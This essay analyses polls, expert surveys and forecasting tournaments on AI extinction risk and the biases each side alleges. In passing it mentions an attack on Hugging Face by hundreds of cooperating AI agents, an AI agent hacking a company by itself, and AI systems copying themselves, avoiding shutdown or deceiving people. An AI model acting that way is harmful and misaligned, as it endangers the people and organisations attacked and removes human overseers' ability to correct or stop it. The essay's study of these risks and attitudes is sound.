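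The 17% who chose "almost certain" are harder to explain as a matter of vocabulary. Some may have been persuaded by the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, and some may believe in a coming apocalypse of the kind that Billet and colleagues studied. Others may have wanted only to express strong disapproval of AI.

Most people who voted for either major candidate in the 2024 presidential election saw at least a moderate risk of catastrophe (70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that views did not closely follow age or partisanship. It also reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it. This fits Rafe and colleagues' study, in which people worried about one AI harm tended to worry about the rest.

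The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News found the same order with different questions. If the Hugging Face case had dominated people's thinking, more of them would probably have chosen autonomous agents. But this result doesn't show whether the share who chose them has changed since June, when it could have been 15% or already 33%.

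Each answer covers concerns of both camps. People who use AI to do harm include a criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner and a terrorist who designs a virus that could kill millions. An AI agent that hacks a company by itself does present harm, but the catastrophic-risk camp also cites such cases as evidence about the future. The 52% therefore does not measure support for putting present harms first.

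### Wording, timing and evidence

The figure for June is missing because pollsters often write new questions in response to the news, so the first measurement comes after the event that prompted it. Comparing those results with earlier opinion means using an older question with different wording. The four September polls all asked about slowing or stopping AI development, and they show how much wording can affect the results.

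| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | AI is "good enough" and companies should pause, or they should continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down would be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| CBS News | Stop, slow down or carry on | Very few would stop completely; people preferred to slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until experts can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

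About 48% of Americans appear to want a halt if the only alternative is to carry on, but only 30% do when they can also choose a slowdown. Millions of people are unlikely to have changed their minds within days. This 18-point gap is six times as large as the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series, so comparing differently worded polls could easily suggest a false trend or hide a real one.

Another problem is that the attack, the resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the calls for a slowdown all came within about ten weeks. A respondent in mid-September might have been reacting to any of them, or to layoffs, data centres or the coming midterm elections. A poll taken in the first days of August would have helped to separate the effect of the attack from that of the warnings, since Amodei's essay and the resignation both came in September.

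Even a well-timed poll with identical wording could not show that a rise was an error. People may have changed their minds because they had learned something. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that companies cannot reliably contain their most capable agents. Suppose also that an attack like July's had a 60% chance of happening by now if that is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the person should now believe it with probability

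(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%

In this example, a jump from 20% to 43% in a poll is the correct response, even though it might look like panic. A jump to 90% would be an overreaction, and so would the same jump from 20% to 43% in the belief that AI will kill everyone.

The warnings are also evidence, at least for people who trust the speakers. About half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person can distrust an executive and still believe a warning that seems to go against the executive's interests. Someone who thinks the warning is marketing has no reason to change their beliefs because of it. If they still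 remember it and feel more afraid, that would be a clearer case of the availability heuristic.

Pollsters could test whether people became concerned because they learned something from the July attack or because the memory was fresh. Concern based on learning should last into the following summer, whereas fear that depends on a fresh memory should fade. This test works only if no new evidence appears that companies have fixed the problem, since that would also lower concern. Researchers could also show some people a news story about the attack and others a dry table of equally informative results from containment tests. If the story raised concern much more than the table, vividness would be the likely reason.

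### Existential concern and internet searches

Before the incidents, Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed the polls available in late 2025 and concluded that there was "no strong evidence for growing public concern about widespread existential risks". In various polls, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share was steady, but some polls showed growing concern about particular harms such as job loss and deepfakes.

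Whether existential concern grew in 2026 remains open, because neither September question matches the earlier ones. Compared with that 60%, the 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll would suggest that the incidents raised concern by 13 points, while Politico's 63% would suggest almost no change. Concern was already high in 2023, when 70% of respondents to a national poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The claim that existential concern was flat up to 2025 therefore still stands. The other trend seen in 2025 did continue, as Pew Research Center and Gallup both found more people expecting job losses.

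Trippenbach and colleagues also examined internet searches, which have an advantage over poll answers because no pollster prompts them. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the statement on extinction risk and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots, including Adam Raine's.

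On this evidence, reports about one teenager did more to make people look up AI regulation than three years of warnings about risks to all of humanity. This is consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues, who link such cases to the availability heuristic. Having an identifiable victim may also have contributed. But American newspapers reported Sewell Setzer's death in October 2024, apparently without a comparable rise in interest, so a vivid case does not always have this effect.

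The search data also have simpler problems. Someone worried about extinction is more likely to type "will AI kill us" than "AI extinction", a phrase researchers use. Stories about the suicides often discussed lawsuits and new rules, and readers may have searched for words they had just seen. Services such as Google Trends report searches relative to a peak, so a level near zero may just mean that a later surge was much larger. People can also search out of curiosity without being concerned, and the data don't distinguish a frightened parent from a student writing an essay on AI law.

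### Concern and priority

People act on very few of the things that concern them. Political scientists use the word "salience" for how important people think an issue is compared with others. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions mostly determine policy, even if a large majority would support strong rules when asked.

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, yet respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap for extinction in general.

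AI may rank low partly because people count some of their worries about it under other problems. Someone who fears losing a job to AI could count that as unemployment, and a parent who fears what a chatbot might tell a depressed child could count it as mental health. Both problems ranked above AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as one part of a system that already makes their lives less secure. Fear of an AI takeover doesn't fit a familiar category in the same way, so a ranking like this may understate concern about present harms from AI more than concern about catastrophic risk.

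None of the September 2026 results include a ranking of AI against other national problems. The 73% of people concerned about human survival don't establish where AI would rank, because if 85% were concerned about each of ten other problems, AI would come eleventh. Support for regulation doesn't establish AI's rank either. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but most respondents would lose nothing they would notice if AI developed more slowly.

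Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll faced a slightly harder choice. By 73% to 23%, they said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. CBS News found that most people still thought the country needed to develop AI faster than China. These questions set one goal for AI against another. Respondents did not have to choose between an AI bill and a hospital bill, as a legislator does, or between helping victims of fraud today and preventing a catastrophe that may never happen, which is the choice that divides the two camps.

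A better measure would be an open question about the country's most important problem, which pollsters could repeat in the same words every month. If more people named AI, pollsters would also need to ask why, because some might be bothered by a local data centre and others afraid of extinction.

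## Surveys and forecasts from experts

Commentators often judge public fear of AI by comparing it with what experts think. The comparison can reveal bias only if expertise at least weakens the four tendencies. Research on whether it does began with hazards for which death tolls exist.

### Experts and annual deaths

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, people rated nuclear power as the riskiest hazard but expected it to cause the fewest deaths. The researchers also asked 15 professional risk assessors to rate their list of 30 activities and technologies. The table compares the experts' rankings with those of members of the League of Women Voters, with 1 as the riskiest.

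| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 17 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |

The experts' risk ratings correlated at 0.92 with each hazard's annual deaths. For three groups of laypeople, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62, and their ratings also rose with dread and with a hazard's potential to kill many people at once. Many readers concluded that experts perceive the real risk, while the public's perceptions reflect its fears.

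Gene Rowe and George Wright challenged that reading in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001). They reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts' judgments of risk differ from the public's or are more accurate. The 15 experts of 1979 included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, none of whom could have had special knowledge of all 30 hazards. In later studies, the experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic traits that predict how people rate risk. If most of the engineers in a study are men, for example, they may rate the risk of nuclear waste as low partly because men tend to rate hazards as less risky than women do.

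The standard of accuracy was also partly circular. Anyone who knows the death statistics and takes "risk" to mean annual deaths will give ratings that match them. The correlation of 0.92 could therefore reflect what the experts had read and how they understood the question. They might have been as prone to dread as anyone else when judging risks without such statistics.

### An event with no death toll

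There are no such statistics for human extinction. If AI had a 1% chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths a year, but the recorded toll would be zero in every year before the extinction.

The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low, even for catastrophes that would leave survivors. If AI had a 26% chance each year of killing a tenth of humanity, the chance of ten years without such a disaster would still be 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without one therefore rule out only annual risks above about 26%.

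*Big bang, low bar* compares this problem with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large set of trials to consult either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities that experts derive from qualitative evidence. They cannot avoid the choice by waiting, because doing nothing is one of the options.

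The Pascal's mugging objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any action by describing a big enough disaster. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, though the strength of this reply depends on how reliable those probabilities are.

### Estimates from AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, each person saw only one wording of the question.

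| Survey | Cause or period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Human inability to control advanced AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
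| 2024 | Future AI advances | – | 10% | 18.3% |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so the answers cannot reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the warnings that followed.

The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of respondents change their answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024 the figure was 51% across three wordings. Researchers may have become somewhat more worried, but the doubled median overstates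 the change.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. The 51% who gave at least 10% were about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. Nobody knows whether the researchers who did not reply were less worried. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

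The survey still covers a much broader group of experts than newspapers quote. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. Readers will probably remember the coin toss more easily than a median of 10%.

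### Signs of the tendencies in experts' answers

One of the survey's wording effects looks like an error in reasoning. In both 2022 and 2023, researchers gave a higher probability to extinction through a failure to control AI than to extinction from AI in general, which includes the first event and so must be at least as probable. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

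Tversky and Kahneman's account of scenarios would explain the higher answers to the second question. On that account, an event seems more probable when a compelling story leads to it. "Human inability to control" advanced AI suggests such a story, while "future AI advances" gives respondents nothing specific to imagine. Some respondents may instead have read the second question as asking what would happen *if* humans lost control, which would justify a higher answer. Either way, the AI researchers were not simply reporting a fixed probability they already had in mind.

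Experts' forecasts of AI progress also depend on the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined answer was 17 years. It gave others a set of dates and asked for the probability of reaching that point by each one, and their answers implied 34 years. In 2024, researchers put the same milestone at 2042 but expected to wait until 2098 for a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a 56-year gap is hard to justify. These differences are much smaller than the one the Forecasting Research Institute found when it changed its answer format for the public, but that comparison concerned tiny probabilities.

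Scope insensitivity may affect experts' priorities too. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, about 70% for dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and only 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. If a researcher's 10% estimate referred entirely to extinction, it would imply 800 million expected deaths, far more than deepfakes could plausibly cause.

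That order has other possible explanations. Much of the 10% may refer to events more than 30 years away or to disempowerment without mass death, and "concern" can mean likelihood, severity or both. Different respondents may also have answered the two questions, so the survey cannot show whether the same person gave extinction a high probability and then ranked deepfakes as a greater concern.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. Portfolio cites a study that avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk. That result is compatible with a median of 10%, but it suggests that few researchers think of extinction first unless somebody raises it.

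### Optimism and fear in the same people

The experts surveyed in 1979 were much less worried about nuclear power than the public was. AI experts also have a more favourable overall view of their technology than the public does. In Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults.

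Experts who expect AI to be positive overall can still put a substantial probability on disaster. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good long-run outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Someone who expects an 85% chance of great benefits and a 10% chance of extinction would tell Pew Research Center that AI will be positive, and might also sign a statement warning of extinction.

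A survey by the publication Cybernews found similarly mixed views in October 2026, after the incidents. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity. But 30.4% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, while 34% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Because the Cybernews sample was small and the questions were different, this gap is not evidence that researchers' views changed.

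### Forecasters and specialists

Expertise in building AI differs from skill at forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The specialists gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

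The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Good judgement about next year's elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event in 2090. The specialists knew more about AI, but most had no comparable record of checkable forecasts.

The institute now follows a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose shorter-term forecasts it can check as events unfold. As Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report, each expert's own uncertainty accounts for about half the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for the rest. The total variance is

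V = (average of the experts' own variances) + (variance of their central forecasts)

Suppose half the experts expect AI to assist with 10% of working hours and half expect 30%, and each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast and the variance between the experts' expected values are then both 100, so the total variance V is 200 and the overall standard deviation is about 14 points. Someone who consulted only one expert would see a standard deviation of 10 points.

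Expert forecasts are also easy to misunderstand. One question asked the panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism, as recorded in a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. These are different measures, because an expert who is certain that rapid progress will not happen could still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it did.

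In late spring 2026, the institute asked about the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. A *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr treats the institute's surveys as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone, and concludes that it probably won't but that the odds are worryingly high. Humanity would survive many disasters that kill at least 10% of people, so estimates for this question should be higher than estimates for extinction.

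NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the other threshold. A severe cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the definition, so we may learn very little from the 10% about the risk of mass death.

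### Familiarity with the arguments

Some people who fear catastrophe believe that other experts would agree with them if they knew the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students about their knowledge of AI safety and their opinions of its claims. One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

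People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. They were also less likely to think that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others). Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing its literature than from disagreeing with it.

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so one explains about 5% of the variance in the other. A few safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. Field's results probably include only seven of them, because all nine of their average ratings are whole numbers divided by seven. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. If these seven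 made up 8% of the sample and scored two points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale (with a standard deviation of 1.3), they would produce a correlation of about −0.17 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

Field also gave each participant one of four passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. Only about 22 people per passage stayed to answer the later questions, so the survey could have missed a modest effect, but a short reading clearly did not convince the sceptics. In Kestin and Soares' Harvard audience, people who already knew the arguments well were about as worried before the talk as everyone else.

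### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer exchange of arguments, held in April and May 2023, between 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were specialists whom the institute found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

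The participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
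| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Measured in log-odds, where a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as one from 10% to 18%, it shrank by only 8%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their forecasts.

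Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics had spent more time on the subject than most AI researchers ever will. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity was not the main reason for these sceptics' low estimates. But the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, so undecided researchers might respond differently. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the project.

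Scientists in other adversarial collaborations seldom give up their theories either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants described a change in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Many such collaborations run an experiment that both sides have agreed on in advance. Participants in the AI project had no such result to consider, because most of its questions resolve in 2030.

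The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

An invented example shows why the answer to an informative question can do so little to resolve a disagreement. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and thinks the tests have an 80% chance of finding these abilities. That person would move to 28% if the tests found them and to 13% if they didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 25%, as consistent beliefs require. A sceptic starts at 0.1%, gives the finding a 10% chance, and would move to 0.55% with it and 0.05% without it. If the tests find the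 abilities, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, but the gap between the two people grows from 24.9 to about 27.5 percentage points. If they don't, the gap falls to about 13 points.

The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, though theoretical arguments did not. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together, is at least a partial demonstration. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether such cases persuade the sceptics as they predicted.

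Many of the sceptics also considered their own low forecasts worryingly high, so they were evidently not treating a small probability as zero. A 0.12% chance of extinction, in a population of eight billion, is an expected loss of 9.6 million lives.

### Three explanations of the disagreement

Experts may disagree because each recalls cases from their own work. An engineer who repairs hiring programs remembers biased decisions, while a researcher who tests whether AI systems deceive people remembers deceptions. Alternatively, experts may have chosen their fields because of worries they already had. They may also hold different assumptions about how the world works, and so draw different conclusions from the same facts.

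All three explanations predict that people who know more about AI safety will be more concerned about catastrophe, so Field's correlation is not evidence for one over the others.

| Explanation | Why familiarity and concern would go together | Evidence that would support it specifically |
|---|---|---|
| Cases recalled from work | Studying AI safety supplies memorable failures and scenarios | Estimates change after people move to a different kind of work |
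| Choice of field | Worried people seek out the literature | Future specialists are already more worried before they begin |
| Background models | People who expect AI to act like an agent find the literature both interesting and convincing | Differences in general assumptions predict estimates among people with similar work and earlier worries |

The evidence for recall is the weakest. The AI Impacts respondents' higher estimates for loss of control suggest that an easily imagined scenario can influence experts. But while Pachur and colleagues counted the cases that students could remember for different causes of death, none of these surveys did the same with experts and AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, recorded which risks they specialised in. About 46% had expertise in AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, and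 19% in the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Comparing specialists' ratings of their own subjects with other people's ratings of them would be a useful start, though people who chose a subject out of worry would also rate it highly.

Choice of field certainly shaped some of the samples. Most of Field's safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration came through networks that treat AI as a major threat. The 2024 AI Impacts results show how much such recruitment could affect a group's estimates. Of the researchers who answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. If a field recruited only from those who gave at least 10%, its median would be about 25%, which is where the concerned group began, even if nobody learned anything after joining.

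Half of a general sample of AI researchers gave at least 10%, and the choice to join the safety field cannot explain this, since most of them work on other subjects. Career choice could even lower the sample's estimates, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone have a reason not to build it, and some who do build it later resign. Those who remain may be less worried than equally knowledgeable people outside the field.

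Background models have the most direct support. Field found that beliefs clustered. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that someone can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw advanced AI as more like a new species that would develop its own drive to preserve itself. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups agreed almost exactly on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but their dates for the end of human dominance were 405 years apart.

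They also disagreed about how much to trust an argument with many steps. Suppose AI causes extinction only if six things all happen. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%. At 70% each, the risk is 12%, and at 32% each, it is about 0.1%, which was the sceptics' starting estimate. Moderate doubts about every step can change the estimate several hundredfold.

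The same arithmetic can support the concerned group. A reader commenting on the institute's summary pointed out that this group's own account of its position began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. If survival needs six successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of disaster is 47%. People who disagree about whether survival or disaster requires the long chain of events will disagree about the risk, even if they estimate each step equally carefully.

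These general assumptions could have come from memorable cases or earlier worries, and people may adjust them to fit a conclusion they already hold. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to follow students from before they choose a specialism and record each year their risk estimates, general assumptions and the AI cases they can recall. If future safety researchers were already more worried in the first year, choice of field would explain part of the gap. If the students' estimates diverged only after they started different jobs, and changed again when they switched jobs, recalled cases would be a better explanation.

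## How each camp accuses the other of bias

Surveys show that people disagree about AI catastrophe, but they rarely show why a given person holds their view. Writers on both sides have offered psychological explanations, some for why people neglect a possible catastrophe and others for why people fear one. However, many of the best-known criticisms of the fear of catastrophe are about evidence, urgency or money rather than psychology.

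### Why people might neglect a catastrophe

The fullest case comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He covers every danger that could end humanity, from asteroids to AI, and asks why so few people work on them. He does not compare AI catastrophe with present AI harms, so his argument would have to be extended to that comparison to support an accusation of bias against the present-harms camp.

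Yudkowsky uses the availability heuristic to argue that people underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He adds that protection against small disasters can leave people less prepared for large ones, and cites research by Ian Burton and colleagues on dams and levees. These made floods rarer, so people took fewer precautions, and the floods that still came did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Something similar could happen if an AI company fixed so many small faults that its customers stopped preparing for a large one.

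He argues that, because of scope insensitivity, people do not become ten times as determined to prevent a disaster when its possible toll rises from 10 million to 100 million. One of his examples is Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell's study of chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In the formula R = X × N^b, where R is the payment and N is the risk, that gives an exponent b of about 0.22. Tight budgets cannot easily explain the result, since $15 is a small sum.

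Yudkowsky also offers an explanation based on affect. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who learned about a technology's benefits came to see it as less risky, even though they had learned nothing about its risks. Yudkowsky says he once made this mistake. He expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it, but he became worried when he studied the subject in detail. This explanation fits AI enthusiasts better than the present-harms camp, whose members are seldom enthusiastic about AI.

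Davies and Roy-Stang come closer to saying that people who put present harms first are biased. They point to the representativeness heuristic, which is judging a whole category by a typical example. If algorithmic bias dominates the news for a while, people may treat it as the typical AI problem and give it too much attention. Davies and Roy-Stang also point to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. Policymakers who now think algorithmic bias was obvious all along may write rules for known harms and fail to imagine others.

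These predictions are plausible, but Davies and Roy-Stang mostly suggest experiments that could test them. They also describe errors in the opposite direction. A few safety failures might convince people that AI in general is uncontrollable, and someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe might adopt their view without examining it. Even their example of scope insensitivity involves a present harm. ChatGPT gained 100 million regular users in two months, so false information it spread could reach a huge number of people. Someone who responds weakly to large numbers will underrate that harm too.

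Some of these charges apply to the people who build AI. Davies and Roy-Stang cite evidence that people overestimate their control over events, especially under stress and competition, and suggest that developers racing to release a product may therefore test it too little. Psychologists have also found that people come to like things they see often, so a team might trust a system partly because they have worked with it for months. Neither tendency is a reason to prioritize the harms of biased software over the risk of extinction.

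### Why people might fear a catastrophe

Critics of the catastrophic-risk camp often mention films. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared his warning to science-fiction blockbusters and urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". This is a version of the availability charge, in which the example that comes to mind is from a film. They also argue that experts have warned for years about AI risks that are already real, a separate argument that doesn't depend on the influence of films.

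Fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries, a mistake he called generalization from fictional evidence. He argued that people know the story is invented but recall it as if it had happened once and could happen again. Yet he thinks films may make people too calm, because in films the world is usually saved. The same films are therefore used as evidence both that people worry too much and that they worry too little.

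The experimental support for either claim is indirect. Yudkowsky relies on research on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of United Nations members that are African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Yudkowsky reasons that a whole film should influence people more than a number on a wheel. That may be true, but a film is very different from a number. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest future experiments on how fictional examples affect judgements about AI.

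Other critics object to frightening language. A 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (reported in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some critics of AI of exaggerating threats to terrify the public and policymakers into extreme measures. It also complains that existential risk gets most of the attention in news coverage, but the study of news from 27 countries found that existential risk ranked fifth of six types of risk in most regions.

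These objections come close to an accusation about dread risk. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the catastrophic-risk camp's vision of AI as a godlike, ungovernable entity that could kill everyone, a vision with several of the qualities that make people dread a hazard. But a description can be both frightening and accurate. To show that dread has distorted someone's judgement, a critic would have to do more than call a warning "fearmongering". They would have to show that the person considers AI worse than a less frightening danger that is equally likely and equally deadly.

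In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some reasoning about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the reward for belief is infinite. If someone treats the loss of all future generations as infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives the same infinite expected loss, whether it is 10% or one in a trillion.

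That conclusion looks like probability neglect, but it comes from a calculation rather than fear. The conclusion also no longer holds if the loss is finite, because the expected loss then falls with the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% probability of a finite catastrophe would justify drastic action, but they object that nobody has a sound basis for the 1% estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that fear of catastrophe spreads within groups. They argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that colleagues then reinforce this belief. In the AI safety community, they argue, a high "p(doom)", or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, has become a way to signal commitment, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Group membership could help explain why some people are much more worried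 than others. Films about dangerous machines explain this less well, because almost everyone has seen them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure the size of the group effect.

### Can track records reveal exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers without anyone noticing. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%.

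Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the second forecaster's error on those events is small. The expected difference between their average scores, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, is therefore on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck makes scores vary much more than that. If individual scores have a variance of 0.1, the standard deviation of an average over *N* events is √(0.1/*N*), which falls well below 0.0001 only after each forecaster has answered something like a hundred million questions.

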